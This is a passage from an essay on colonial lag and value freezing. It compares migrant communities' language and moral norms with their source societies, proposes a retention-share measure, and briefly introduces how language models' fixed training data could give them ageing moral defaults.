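# Colonial lag, frozen norms and the ageing moral defaults of language models

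## What it means for a norm to be frozen, and how to measure it

Colonial lag is the hypothesis that when people leave a country and settle together elsewhere, their language changes more slowly than that of the people who stay behind. Value freezing is the corresponding claim about morals, that migrants keep the norms their homeland had when they left, while the homeland changes. A similar question applies to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model learns from a fixed body of text and stays in use while the society that wrote the text changes.

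The dowry among Greek and Italian families in Australia is the sort of custom people mean by a frozen norm. For *Tales of glory boxes, suitcases and dreams*, Palaktsoglou, Cosmini-Rose and colleagues interviewed 80 migrants from Greece and southern Italy who had settled in South Australia after the Second World War. In the places they came from, a bride's family was expected to provide property, money or at least a "glory box", a chest of sheets, towels, quilts and nightgowns, and to lay out its contents for guests to inspect before the wedding. In the 1970s and 1980s families in Australia still expected their daughters to have a glory box, though Greece abolished the dowry in 1983. Some parents bought the linen on visits to Greece or Italy and shipped it back in trunks.

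Some Greeks see a piece of the 1950s preserved in the Greek-Australian community. An opinion column in Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper, quotes a new arrival who describes the established community as "trapped in the traditions" of its home villages. Khan (2018), in *Diaspora culture are often more conservative*, calls the preservation of old-fashioned norms among emigrants "a cultural universal".

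The Greeks of Adelaide are a transplanted community, a group that has settled away from the society it came from and continues as a group in its new home. Greece is their source society and Australia their host society. The snapshot is the state of a language or a set of norms when contact with the source stopped. For most migrants contact never quite stops, so the date of departure is usually used instead. Migrants also leave at different times. The writer Yiannis Lillis, quoted in the Neos Kosmos column, argued in 1957 that Australia's prewar and postwar Greeks had little in common in their values, because the earlier migrants had grown up with the strict morality of the 1900s and the later ones with war and occupation. On his account, the community had at least two snapshots of Greece.

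### Four patterns that look alike

A community can differ from its source because it kept an old feature, changed more slowly, changed in another direction, or was different from the start, and the dowry story includes all four.

An old custom that emigrants have kept is not evidence of lag if people in their home country have kept it too. For example, Greek families in both Australia and Greece still follow the custom of making the bridal bed. Young unmarried women make up the couple's bed with the best linen, somebody places a small boy on it so that the couple will have sons, and the guests throw rice, rose petals and money.

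Showing that a norm changed more slowly in one place than in another requires dates from both. The glory boxes of the 1970s are weaker evidence that the Australian families were slower than they first seem, because the dowry was still lawful in Greece at the time, and Palaktsoglou and colleagues do not count how many families there were still filling a chest. They also report that the custom has since shrunk to much the same remnant in Adelaide, Greece and Italy, namely some linen and a wedding reception.

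Families in the villages had shown their standing through the embroidery and the number of sheets, but in Australia they came to show it through the wedding party. The first generation had held its wedding feasts at the parents' house. In the 1960s more than one wealthy family in Adelaide invited up to a thousand guests, and in 1970 one couple gave their daughter a reception for 500, a mink coat, three diamond rings and gold sovereigns.

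Many Greek women migrated alone, through schemes for domestic servants and factory workers, and came from poor rural families that could offer little or no dowry. If their granddaughters have no interest in dowries, that may not be a change. First settlers are seldom a fair sample of the source society, and their lasting influence is called the founder effect.

People have long conflated these patterns. Hundt (2009), in *Colonial lag, colonial innovation or simply language change?*, quotes the philologist Alexander Ellis, who wrote in 1869, long before the term "colonial lag" existed, that the language of emigrants undergoes "a kind of arrest of development". In the same sentence Ellis added that it "alters more slowly than the mother tongue, and in a different direction". A language might do each of these things in different parts of its grammar or vocabulary, but no single feature can do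 all of them at once.

Old features can also mislead people about which side has changed more slowly. A reader who signs as SY pointed out in reply to Khan that if two copies of one dialect change at the same rate, each will still look archaic from the standpoint of the other. Suppose two communities start with the same 100 customs and each drops 20 of them, at random and independently. Of the 20 that the source community dropped, the emigrants will on average still have 16. A visitor from the source will therefore find about 16 outdated customs among the emigrants, but an emigrant who visits the source will also find about 16 there, even though both sides have changed at the same rate. Showing a lag requires counting the changes on both sides, because even a long list of old customs on one side is not enough.

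New customs can also be mistaken for old ones. The Irish Times (2024) describes the St Patrick's Day parade as an import to Ireland, although it looks like a custom the Irish took to America. According to the newspaper, Ireland held no parade until the early 20th century and later used one to attract Irish-American tourists. Dublin's first parade took place in 1931, and pubs stayed shut on the day until the 1970s, according to The Conversation's *Here's why St Patrick's Day and the craic are two of Ireland's greatest myths*.

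### The retention share and the matched year

For norms that surveys can track, a little arithmetic helps. Let S0 be the share of people in the source society who approved of some practice when the emigrants left, S1 the share who approve now, and C1 the share in the transplanted community who approve now. Then

retention share = (S1 − C1) / (S1 − S0)

The share is the distance by which the community now trails the source, divided by the distance the source has moved since departure. A share of 1 means the community is where the source was at departure, and a share of 0 means it matches the source today. A share below 0 means the community has moved further than the source in the same direction. A share above 1 means the source's old position lies between the community's current position and the source's.

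The same gap can also be measured in years. The matched year is the year in which the source society held the value that the community shows now, and the lag is the number of years since then.

In an invented example, approval of a practice in the source society rises one point a year, from 20% in 1970 to 70% in 2020. The emigrants leave in 1970, and in 2020 approval in their community is 45%. The retention share is (70 − 45) / (70 − 20), or 0.5. Approval in the source society reached 45% in 1995, so the matched year is 1995 and the lag is 25 years.

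Measuring gaps in years has a precedent in statistics. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, proposed comparing two series by when each reaches a given level, as well as by their levels at a given date. In *S-TIME-DISTANCE* (2018), which applies the method to health, the gap in life expectancy between women and men in the European Union is under 7% as a difference in level but 26 years as a difference in time. Both figures are useful because a small disagreement becomes a long lag when a source changes slowly.

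Neither figure shows how the community reached its current level of approval. In the 45% example, the emigrants may have been typical of the source society, with 20% approving when they left, and then moved halfway to the source's current level. Or they may have been unusually approving, with 45% approving when they left and no change in the fifty years since. The retention share is 0.5 in both cases, and the matched year and lag are also the same. Only the second community is frozen, at a value that the source society as a whole did not reach until 1995.

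What separates the two stories is C0, the community's own value at departure. With C0 in hand the share splits into parts:

retention share = 1 − (C1 − C0) / (S1 − S0) − (C0 − S0) / (S1 − S0)

The first fraction is the community's own movement since it left and the second is its head start, both in units of the source's movement. For the emigrants who moved halfway the sum is 1 − 0.5 − 0. For those who never moved it is 1 − 0 − 0.5. The four patterns look like this when the source goes from 20% to 70%:

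| Pattern (invented figures) | Community in 1970 (C0) | Community in 2020 (C1) | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the old norm | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Changed more slowly | 20% | 45% | 0.5 |
| Changed in another direction | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Different from the start, then still | 45% | 45% | 0.5 |

Present-day figures for the community are not enough to distinguish the second row from the fourth. The best additional evidence is a survey of the emigrants taken around the time they left. If none exists, figures for the region, class and age group they came from are a better guess at C0 than the national average. Even with this evidence, the cause of any movement remains uncertain, because a community that moved halfway may have been following either the source or the host society.

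C1 also has to describe the whole community, and the most visible members may not represent it. Cork's St Patrick's parade included a gay and lesbian float in 1992. In New York, according to The Irish Times' *The struggle for LGBT inclusion in US St Patrick’s Day parades*, the dispute over letting an Irish gay group march lasted until 2016. The people keeping the group out were parade organisers, at first from the Ancient Order of Hibernians, a Catholic fraternal society. RTÉ's *Strong attraction for Irish-Americans to Irish heritage* summarises a later poll of 736 Irish Americans, in which 3% belonged to the order. On marriage equality and LGBTQ rights, those who sided with the Democrats outnumbered those who sided with the Republicans by 25 points, and only 13% thought that Ireland had become too liberal. The poll cannot settle what Irish Americans at large thought in 1992, but it suggests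 that the 24-year gap between Cork and New York reflects the organisers' views more than the community's.

### Where the measure breaks down

If the source has not changed, S1 − S0 is zero and the retention share is undefined. If the source has barely changed, small differences between communities produce large differences in the share. For example, if the source has gone from 50% to 52%, a community at 49% gets a share of 1.5 and a community at 53% gets −0.5. The two communities are only four points apart, and the poll of Irish Americans alone had a margin of error of 3.8 points.

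Public opinion often changes very little between surveys. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,360 cases, across 72 countries, in which surveys had asked the same question in the same country in two different years. They scored each change in opinion from 0 to 1 by how far the answers had shifted along the response scale. In 2,607 cases, about a quarter, the score was 0.03 or less, which for a yes-or-no question means a shift of at most three percentage points. Those shifts are too small to use for computing a retention share.

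The same data show that reducing a norm to the most common answer can make it look frozen while a large part of the population is abandoning it. In Bangladesh the share calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the cases with a real shift in opinion.

Reversals in opinion cause bigger problems. Gallup's *Americans Prefer Tempered Crime-Fighting Methods* records that 59% of Americans supported the death penalty for murder when Gallup first asked in 1936. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, reports that support fell to a low of 42% in 1966, stood at 49% in 1971 and rose to 80% in 1994. It then fell again, and in November Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reported 49%.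 For a community of Americans who left in 1971, S0 and S1 would both be 49%, so their retention share would be undefined, even though opinion at home rose 31 points and fell 31 points after they left. If the community's support is now 60%, the matched year could be before the 1994 peak or after it. If it is 49%, they could be 55 years behind or fully up to date.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, offer a check for this. They used the World Values Survey to follow 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023 and plotted each one's path on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. They then divided the straight-line distance between a country's first and last positions by the full length of its path. The result is 1 for a country that never changed direction and close to 0 for one that returned to where it began. American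 opinion on the death penalty from 1971 to 2026 would score 0. Ten countries had moved clearly in one direction, four had hardly moved, seven may have reversed direction, and the surveys could not establish the shape of the other nineteen paths. Answers to a single question may change more steadily than these broad averages. Still, the invented example assumes a steady climb for simplicity, and where the real path bends, it is more honest to give the whole path and every year that matches.

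### How a language model is made and fixed

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers gather training text of many different dates, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and adjust the weights to improve the predictions. The society that wrote this text is the model's source society, and the date after which the text stops is the knowledge cutoff. Developers then shape how the model answers, using sample answers, ratings of its replies and written principles. This stage is called post-training. After release, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, even when the model reads a recent article that a user pastes in or that it finds through a web search. A lasting change to the weights takes further training. A model's moral default is the moral judgement it gives when nobody has told it which standpoint to take, for example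 when a user asks, "Is it wrong for a bride's family to pay a dowry?" The question "What did Greeks in 1960 think of dowries?" is instead about history, and a model might answer it correctly whatever its moral default is.

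## What transplanted languages keep and what they change

Linguists have argued over colonial lag since the nineteenth century, and they often have better evidence than researchers who study norms. Letters, dialect surveys and recordings show how emigrants, and sometimes the people they left behind, spoke and wrote. Some old features lasted longer abroad, but other features of the same varieties changed at least as fast as they did at home.

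### From "arrest of development" to "colonial lag"

Ellis's remark about an arrest of development concerned pronunciation, and from it Ellis concluded that American speech was archaic compared with British speech. Others soon qualified this, including Bryant, who pointed out in 1907 that American English was both conservative and innovative, with the clearest innovations in its vocabulary (cited in Hundt's chapter in Rohdenburg and Schlüter's edited volume).

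The linguist Albert Marckwardt coined the term "colonial lag" in *American English* (1958) and applied it to culture as well as speech. He claimed only that "certain features" of a transplanted civilisation stay the same for a time. He argued by analogy that a people, their language and their culture need time to adapt to a new environment, just as a geranium or a brook trout does. The analogy supports a delay rather than a permanent freeze, since the organism does eventually adapt. It also gives no evidence that customs change in the same way as pronunciation.

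### Features that lasted longer abroad

The best-known American example is the r in "car" and "hard". English people still pronounced it when the first colonists left for Virginia and Massachusetts in the early seventeenth century. Speakers in south-eastern England mostly lost it in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, while most Americans kept it. Another well-known example is "gotten", an ordinary participle of "get" in the seventeenth century that has since dropped out of standard British English but not American. *Late Modern English*, on the website The History of English, gives the popular account that some usages "froze" on reaching America while the British went on changing theirs.

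The r after vowels does not neatly separate American from British speech. Scots, most Irish people and many speakers in south-west England never lost it, so Americans differ here from Londoners more than from the British in general. Americans in eastern New England and parts of the coastal South dropped it too.

Quebec French is a parallel case. After France ceded the colony to Britain in 1763, emigration from France almost stopped. Quebecers still call their three meals *déjeuner*, *dîner* and *souper*, as Parisians did before they moved *dîner* to the evening and began calling breakfast *petit déjeuner*. Some also say *moé* for *moi*, a pronunciation that was respectable in Paris before the Revolution. But French speakers in Belgium and Switzerland, whose French was not carried overseas, have also kept the old meal names. Quebecers have changed the language too, coining *courriel* for email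 when people in France were borrowing the English word.

A change that can be seen arriving late is stronger evidence of colonial lag than an old feature that survives. In 1991 the linguist Merja Kytö compared the use of "can" and "may" in early English and American texts. She found that "can" replaced "may" in some uses earlier and faster in England than in the American colonies. This is lag in the strict sense, because both varieties were changing in the same direction and the American one was behind. *Definition and Examples of Colonial Lag in Language* (2019), a collection of quotations from linguists, includes Terttu Nevalainen's summary of the finding, which is followed by a counterexample from the same period. Third-person verb endings, as in "he goeth" and "he goes", show no such delay.

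### Why linguists came to doubt the general claim

Many Americans believe that people in the Appalachian mountains speak, or spoke until recently, the English of Shakespeare. This is the most popular case for colonial lag in America, but also one of the weakest. Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603, before the first permanent English settlement in America, and Europeans moved into Appalachia between about 1730 and the 1830s. The linguist Michael Montgomery therefore prefers "colonial" or "eighteenth century" as labels for the region's old words, such as "holp" for "helped" and "waiter" for a wedding attendant.

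Even in Appalachian English, archaisms are a minority of the distinctive vocabulary. The first three volumes of the *Dictionary of American Regional English* label 228 items as Appalachian or southern Appalachian. In *The History of American English*, Montgomery reports that only a fairly small portion of the items concentrated in Appalachia today are evidently archaisms, such as "budget" for a pouch. He concludes that, in vocabulary at least, Appalachian English is fundamentally a new variety. Some supposed relics are American inventions. Frost, a nineteenth-century champion of the mountaineers' old speech, traced "pack", meaning "carry", to Chaucer's England. According to the history site Bunk, all the evidence points to an American origin, and one of the earliest examples is an 1804 entry in the journals of the explorers Lewis and Clark.

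The count covers vocabulary, which changes easily, and grammar or pronunciation could have changed more slowly. But Montgomery, writing about American English as a whole in *British and Irish Antecedents* (in Algeo's volume of *The Cambridge History of the English Language*, 2001), called the evidence for lag "selective, often ambiguous or tendentious" and found that it came nowhere near showing any American variety to be more archaic than innovative. *Definition and Examples of Colonial Lag in Language* quotes the passage.

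Manfred Görlach had gone further in *Colonial lag?* (1987, reprinted 1991), arguing that mother countries retain more than their colonies do. Settlers need words for new plants, animals and institutions, and they lose many old words because the colony lacks the things or social distinctions those words described. Britain, meanwhile, spent the past few centuries trying to preserve its linguistic, cultural and political inheritance. Görlach's neatest example is English itself, which began as an emigrant language when settlers brought it to Britain in the fifth century. If emigrants' languages generally stood still, Old English should be full of features that its continental relatives had lost. Görlach found few of these and concluded that its innovations made Old English distinctive.

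Görlach thought the conservatism of British English "incontestable". A post on the Japanese blog hellog〜英語史ブログ, *アメリカ英語に "colonial lag" はあるか (3)* (2012), accepts that American lag is largely a popular myth but objects that the claim of British conservatism needs its own investigation. The objection seems right. Görlach's examples show that settlers innovate a great deal, but neither side of the debate has counted the changes in both British and American English for a fair sample of features.

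Hundt's chapter sorts the differences between British and American English into retentions, innovations, revivals and divergences. Revivals are the easiest to mistake for lag. Americans have been leading a revival of the subjunctive in sentences such as "they demanded that he leave", where many British speakers would say "should leave", according to *The subjunctive mood in Philippine English*, which compares texts from the 1960s and the 1990s. American English is reputed to have preserved this construction, but its older-looking grammar here reflects a recent change. Filipinos, who took their English from Americans, also still prefer the subjunctive to "should". "Gotten" calls for the same caution, because proving that Americans retained it would require texts that show them using it in every generation since they left Britain.

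### Children with nobody to copy

In *New-Dialect Formation* (2004), Peter Trudgill defends a narrower version of colonial lag, based on how changes in speech pass from one generation to the next. He limits the lag to about one generation and attributes it to the situation of the first children born in a colony.

Small children in a settled town talk much like their parents, but as they grow they take on the speech of other children, often older ones. *Creating a New Town koine* (Kerswill and Williams, 2000) describes this shift and why children matter so much for new dialects. Up to about puberty, children can remake their grammar and pronunciation, while adults mostly manage smaller adjustments. Teenagers, who side with their peers against adult norms, may be the source of many innovations. A change in progress therefore advances as each group of children learns it from slightly older children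 and takes it a little further.

That chain breaks in a new colony, where the settlers come from many places and speak many dialects. Dillard writes that the first British migrants to America brought a great diversity of dialects, and that nobody has managed to match the colonial dialects with any one variety from England, Scotland or Ireland. The settlers' children have no established local way of speaking to pick up from one another, and on isolated farms they may have few other children to talk to. So they copy their parents more than children normally do.

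Suppose that in 1850 people in southern England are halfway through dropping some sound. Children in England continue the change, and by 1875 it is nearly complete. Children in the colony learn from parents who left in 1850, so in 1875 they still speak as people in England did 25 years earlier. The next generation grows up with native-born playmates, and change resumes at an ordinary pace, so the delay happens only once. It also depends on the settlers speaking a mixture of dialects. Families who all came from a single village could bring a peer dialect with them, and their children could learn from each other from the start.

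According to Trudgill's theory, after the delay, adult settlers first drop some of the rarest or most conspicuous features of their home dialects. The first children born in the colony then mix the features they hear in highly variable ways, and their own children settle on one dialect. For each sound or form, the version that most settlers brought usually survives. Linguists call the loss of the minority versions levelling.

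Kerswill and Williams observed a new dialect forming in Milton Keynes, an English new town that the government designated in 1967. About twenty years later, researchers recorded 48 children born there, aged four, eight and twelve, along with each child's main caregiver and several elderly people who had grown up in the area. The children's pronunciation had converged substantially, though not completely, across ten features. Conditions in Milton Keynes favoured convergence more than those in a nineteenth-century colony, because the children met at school every day. From this and other cases, Kerswill and Williams conclude that a new dialect settles among either the children or the grandchildren of the migrants, and that the share of children among the newcomers helps determine which.

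### The New Zealand recordings

New Zealand is the best place to test such ideas because the first native speakers of its English lived late enough to be recorded. Between 1946 and 1948, the country's national broadcaster recorded the reminiscences of New Zealanders born between 1850 and 1900, many of them children of the first settlers. These recordings are the main source of data for Trudgill's book, according to a review in Times Higher Education. Elizabeth Gordon led the Origins of New Zealand English project, which was set up to analyse the recordings.

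The recordings support the first half of Trudgill's argument. Gordon and colleagues found that where a speaker's parents came from often predicted how the speaker talked, as expected if children lacked a peer dialect. The later rise of a common accent also fits the argument. Te Ara, the New Zealand government's encyclopedia, links the accent's rapid spread to free compulsory schooling, which began in 1877 and brought children together.

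It is harder to tell whether the old speakers preserved old English. Some of them used constructions such as "they had for to gather the crops", which Trudgill warned need not be survivals from the middle of the nineteenth century. Many changes in English over the past two centuries began in southern England and reached the north, the south-west, Scotland and Ireland late or never. "For to" may therefore be archaic, regional English, Scottish, Irish or all four. A speaker who learned it from an Irish mother uses a form that some people in Ireland also kept using, and so lags behind only the south of England.

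### A change that may never have happened

The linguist David Britain found the opposite mistake in research on the vowel of "mouth" and "house". New Zealanders typically begin it near the vowel of "bed", so "house" sounds to outsiders like "heouse". Standard British speakers begin it with an open "ah". Many linguists had concluded that settlers brought the open vowel and that New Zealanders then raised it, which would make the New Zealand vowel a colonial innovation. David Britain asked in *If A changes to B, make sure A exists* whether ordinary New Zealanders had ever used the open vowel.

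The early descriptions suggest that few did. In notes on New Zealand speech that Ellis printed in 1889, Samuel McBurney reported that more than half of the children observed in Wellington, Napier, Nelson and Christchurch already used the "heouse" type. In 1912 a critic of the local accent complained that no more than three or four in a class of thirty would say "house" correctly. In the recordings of the 1940s, David Britain found no speaker whose usual vowel was fully open.

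One comparison across generations had seemed to show the vowel rising. Nicola Woods took ten elderly speakers from the recordings, all from Otago in the south, and recorded their children in the 1990s. On a scale from 0 for the fully open vowel to 200 for the "heouse" type, the five men averaged 111 and their sons 171, while the women averaged 147 and their daughters 116. Because the two trends ran in opposite directions, the overall average rose only slightly, from 129 to about 144, and the older generation was already well above the standard British vowel. *Archaism and innovation in New Zealand English* (2000) presents this kind of family comparison as a way of telling relics from innovations, but ten families are too few to show where the vowel began.

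David Britain therefore examined where the settlers came from. Of the 258,580 overseas-born people in New Zealand in 1881, 46% came from England, 20% from Scotland, 19% from Ireland and 7% from Australia. The English came mainly from the rural south, which sent far more people for its size than the industrial north did. Nineteenth- and twentieth-century dialect surveys recorded "heouse"-type vowels across most of the regions that sent many emigrants. The open vowel was largely northern, though Ellis also recorded it as one of three variants in London. Interviewers who surveyed 56 traditional speakers in southern England in the 1930s did not find it in their folk speech.

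On this account, New Zealanders inherited their vowel from the settlers, among whom it was already the most common, and levelling removed the alternatives. The open vowel survived mainly as a prestige form for careful speech. David Britain analysed 3,666 examples from the conversation of 75 people in Wellington, recorded in the early 1990s, and found that the typical vowel was still of the "heouse" type. Dialect surveys favour elderly country people, so they may understate how many emigrants spoke in a more standard way. But the emigrants were mostly country people themselves, and opponents of this account have no good evidence of an early period when the open vowel was common.

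The journal version, *When is a change not a change?* (2008), argues that, as a general rule, anyone who reports a change from A to B must show that A existed. Linguists had used standard British English as the starting point because it was the best-known variety, although few of the settlers spoke it. The equivalent mistake with a retention share is to use S0, the national figure, in place of C0. David Britain's *Locating the Baseline of Linguistic Innovations* questions a second supposed innovation in the same way. Many New Zealanders say "grown" as two syllables, "grow-en", but some of the settlers probably did so before they left.

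The rule also helps identify features wrongly taken for retentions. Several linguists proposed that African Americans acquired the habitual "be", as in "she be working", from Irish emigrants before the Civil War, because the two groups use it in strikingly similar ways today. Letters by Irish emigrants are evidence against this. Montgomery reports that the construction spread in Ireland only in the mid-nineteenth century, as people there shifted from Irish to English, which was almost certainly too late to be the source.

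Levelling only partly explains New Zealand English. Bauer (2008) points out that if the majority form among local settlers always won, places with different settlers should have ended up with different dialects. McBurney's notes describe a different mixture in Dunedin, a city founded by Scots, where more than half of the boys used a more open vowel than the children further north. Yet later studies report the "heouse" type in the far south as well, and New Zealand English has become remarkably uniform, so the winning forms must have spread between towns. Schneider (2003) argues that new varieties of English emerge as settlers and the people around them redefine who they are. This would give New Zealanders a reason to converge that Trudgill's majority-based account leaves out.

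### Communities that are a minority

The settlers of New Zealand and America made their language the main one in each country. The children of Greeks in Adelaide, by contrast, go to school in English and may use Greek mostly with relatives. Linguists call Greek in this setting a heritage language, and speakers of heritage languages are a closer comparison for migrants' norms than colonists are.

Heritage speakers may change their language faster than people in the homeland. Kupisch and Polinsky titled their 2022 article on heritage speakers' innovations "Language history on fast forward". On this view, some changes that take centuries in the homeland can appear within a few generations abroad. *Syntactic change in diachrony versus contact-induced change* treats the matter as unsettled, since contact with another language might also change grammar in ways that would not otherwise have occurred.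 Either possibility gives reason to doubt that a small community abroad will preserve an older form of the language.

Researchers have nevertheless used such communities as evidence of earlier speech. African Americans founded settlements in Nova Scotia and the Dominican Republic in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. In the 1980s and 1990s, Shana Poplack and Sali Tagliamonte recorded the settlers' descendants to reconstruct how African Americans had spoken a century and a half earlier. To check the method, they compared their results with recordings of people who had once been enslaved in the American South, and found similar patterns.

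Montgomery welcomed the check but doubted the premise. In Montgomery's view, black Nova Scotians speak a descendant of a transplanted variety, and nobody had compared generations of its speakers to see how much it had changed. Some of the first settlers had also married white neighbours. When Walt Wolfram and Erik Thomas compared generations in a similarly isolated community on the coast of North Carolina, they found large changes. The similarity between speech in Nova Scotia and the American South is still evidence about the features that the two share. It is much weaker evidence about features that only one of them has, because either variety could have lost or gained those since the separation.

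Learners can change a transplanted language even more. Dutch colonists took their language to South Africa, where it became Afrikaans and lost much of the system of verb endings that speakers in the Netherlands kept. Trudgill attributes this to the many adults who learned it as a second language in the early years and passed it on to children. Kerswill and Williams think the mixing of Dutch dialects may also have contributed.

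### Lag in single features

The people of Tristan da Cunha, a remote South Atlantic island with a few hundred inhabitants, keep at least one old feature of British speech. They put an h in front of words that begin with a vowel, so that "apple" becomes "happle", a habit that has almost died out in Britain. Schreier (2019), in */h/ insertion as a 'camouflage archaism'*, analysed a large sample of Tristan speech and traced the habit to the founders' dialects and the competition between them. Schreier concludes that change can stop in a particular feature, but that the mixed dialects colonists form are not conservative as whole systems.

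Fuchs defends colonial lag on the same terms but uses a more neutral name, "feature retention". Retention can matter a great deal for particular features of English abroad, and how long they last depends partly on what other languages people speak and how they have used English in that country. An old feature may persist because a neighbouring language has something similar, rather than because of isolation.

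Features can differ in this way even among people with the same history. In the seventeenth century, migrants from two dialect areas moved into the newly drained Fens of eastern England, and David Britain studied what happened to two of their vowels. Their descendants compromised fairly quickly on the vowel of "kite" and "slide", using one group's version before some consonants and the other's before the rest. The groups also differed on whether "cut" and "put" rhyme, and people in the Fens are only now coming to agree, some three centuries later.

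## Whether migrants' moral norms stay as they were at departure

Researchers studying moral norms seldom have an equivalent of the New Zealand recordings. Almost nobody asked emigrants what they thought of divorce or working wives when they left, so researchers depend mostly on surveys from decades later.

In terms of the retention share, value freezing means that C1 equals C0 while S1 differs from S0. People who call a community frozen often also mean that the children born abroad share their parents' norms. A full test would need the host society's opinions as well as those four figures, to show whether any change in the community's views was towards those of the host society. It should also compare people of the same age from the same kind of place. A community of pensioners from mountain villages will look old-fashioned compared with a whole country, even if the pensioners still in those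 villages think the same way.

Researchers rarely have all of these figures, but a single round of surveys can still rule out some possibilities. Suppose 20% of people in the source society approved of some practice when the emigrants left, 40% approve now, and 80% of people in the host society approve. If the emigrants' views were typical when they left and haven't changed, 20% of them still approve. If they kept pace with the homeland, 40% approve, and if they have partly adapted to the host society, the figure is between 40% and 80%. So when a homeland has been moving towards the host society's norms, a frozen community should be further from the host society than the homeland is. The test fails if the homeland has moved the other way, for example during a religious revival, because a frozen community would then fall between the homeland and the host society, as a partly adapted one would.

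### Migrants and the people they left behind

The 2000 Families study covered families from five regions of Turkey, including those of men who left for jobs in western Europe between 1961 and 1974 and those that stayed. This gave the researchers an unusually good comparison group, because they could compare migrants with people from the same places instead of with the Turkish average. Women who had moved to Europe were more likely to have paid work than women from the same regions who had stayed, and women born in Europe to Turkish families were even more likely to. Neither difference should have appeared if the families had kept the division of labour they left with. But these differences don't show that the families' moral views changed. A woman may take a job because there are more jobs in Germany, while she and her husband still believe that a mother belongs at home.

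Among Greek Australians, too, values persisted more than norms of behaviour. In *From Collectivism to Individualism?*, Rosenthal, Bell and colleagues (1989) surveyed Greek-Australian and Anglo-Australian parents and their young adolescents, and a comparison group in Greece, about family values and how family members ought to behave. The Greek Australians had kept the collectivist values of Greek culture, which put the family or group first, while the Anglo-Australians were more individualistic. But the two Australian groups had drawn closer in their views of proper behaviour. The researchers also found little sign of a cultural gap between Greek-Australian parents and their adolescents. The Adelaide families who moved their display from linen to wedding parties fit the same pattern.

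That is not evidence of freezing, because Greeks in Greece may have kept the same values. To support it, the Greek Australians would have had to be more collectivist than their contemporaries in Greece, and even that would be only suggestive without a survey of Greece from the 1950s.

The survey record for the source society is much longer in Japan's case. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Tokyo has surveyed Japanese "national character" every five years since 1953, with random samples of 3,000 or more adults. In 1971 its researchers also began surveying people of Japanese ancestry in Hawaii, and later did so on the American West Coast and in Brazil (Yoshino, Nikaido and Fujita, 2009, *Cultural Manifold Analysis (CULMAN) of National Character*). They repeated the Honolulu survey in 1978, 1983, 1988 and 2000, so, unusually, there are data from several dates for both Japan and Honolulu.

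Yamaoka (2000), in *Variation in Attitudes and Values Among Japanese Americans and Japanese Brazilians*, found two patterns in the results and doubted the common-sense view that the grandchildren of immigrants will be more assimilated than the children. One pattern was acculturation, the gradual adoption of the host society's ways. The other was a tendency to turn towards Japanese ways of thinking. This second pattern is a problem for value freezing as well as for assimilation. If grandchildren return to a norm that their parents had dropped, they have revived it, much as Americans revived the subjunctive. A survey of the grandchildren alone would then make the norm look as if it had never changed.

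The language of a questionnaire can also create or hide cultural differences. Members of the Honolulu survey team put the same questions to people in different languages in the United States, Egypt and Jordan. People answering in Japanese were the most likely to choose a neutral middle answer and people answering in Arabic the least likely, with English speakers in between but closer to the Arabic speakers. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *Honolulu Survey 2000 and Its Objectives* reports that the language of the questionnaire mattered more than nationality. The team offered a Japanese questionnaire in the early Honolulu surveys but dropped it after a couple of rounds, so some of the apparent Americanisation over the years could be an effect of the switch to English.

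A fair sample is also hard to find. In 2000 the Honolulu team drew 2,101 names from the list of registered voters and interviewed 449 of them (21%). More than a quarter of the people on the list had moved. For smaller groups, researchers may have to go where members gather. Maemura and Kato (2018), in *Values of Okinawan residents and emigrants*, compared 548 residents of Okinawa, a Japanese island prefecture, with 128 North Americans and 65 Latin Americans of Okinawan origin. They recruited the North and Latin Americans at a festival in Okinawa for emigrants and their descendants. People who travel overseas for such a festival probably care more than most about Okinawan traditions.

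### Russians who emigrated and Russians left abroad

Emigrants differ from the people who stayed in more than where they live. They may have been readier to change, since most chose to leave, or the upheaval may have made them hold on to what they knew. Psychologists who follow John Berry expect a long-settled minority to adapt more easily than migrants do, while researchers who study "migrant optimism", mainly in American schools, expect migrants to adapt more easily.

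Hedegaard and Bekhuis (2018), in *A migration effect?*, used the end of the Soviet Union to study whether migrants' norms change after they leave. When it collapsed, about 25 million Russians became a minority in another country "without moving an inch", a phrase the paper quotes. Hedegaard and Bekhuis compared Russians in Estonia, Latvia and Ukraine, whom the European Social Survey had interviewed in 2008, with Russians who had emigrated to Denmark (408 people), the Netherlands (475) and Germany (308). The emigrants answered a separate survey in 2016, and 95% of them had moved after 1989. Both surveys asked whether the government should be responsible for health care for the sick, for the living standards of the old and the unemployed, and for redistributing income. The measure of adaptation was how close the Russians' answers came to those of the majority around them.

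They found no difference in adaptation between the two groups. So the experience of emigrating does not seem to have made people unusually quick or slow to adapt, at least in their views on the welfare state.

The comparison has several limitations. Hedegaard and Bekhuis identified Russians in both surveys by country of birth, so those in the Estonian, Latvian and Ukrainian samples had themselves moved from Russia, many of them presumably when these countries were all part of the Soviet Union. Their neighbours had also lived under the Soviet welfare system, so there was less of a gap to close. In Germany, only 14.5% of the Russians approached filled in the questionnaire. Closeness to the majority also measures adaptation, not whether migrants' norms have frozen. A Russian in Riga who disagrees with Latvians about pensions could agree with today's Russia, with the Soviet Union of 1985 or with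 neither.

### Homosexuality and women's work

Attitudes to homosexuality should be a good test for frozen norms, because they have changed so much in many countries within one lifetime. Röder (2015), in *Immigrants' attitudes towards homosexuality*, used the European Social Survey of 2002 to 2008, which covered immigrants from 186 countries living in 27 European ones. Interviewers asked how strongly people agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Growing up in a less accepting country affected people's answers long after they had moved. But immigrants became more accepting the longer they stayed, and their children were more accepting than they were. Differences between religious groups, especially between Muslims and others, lasted into the second generation.

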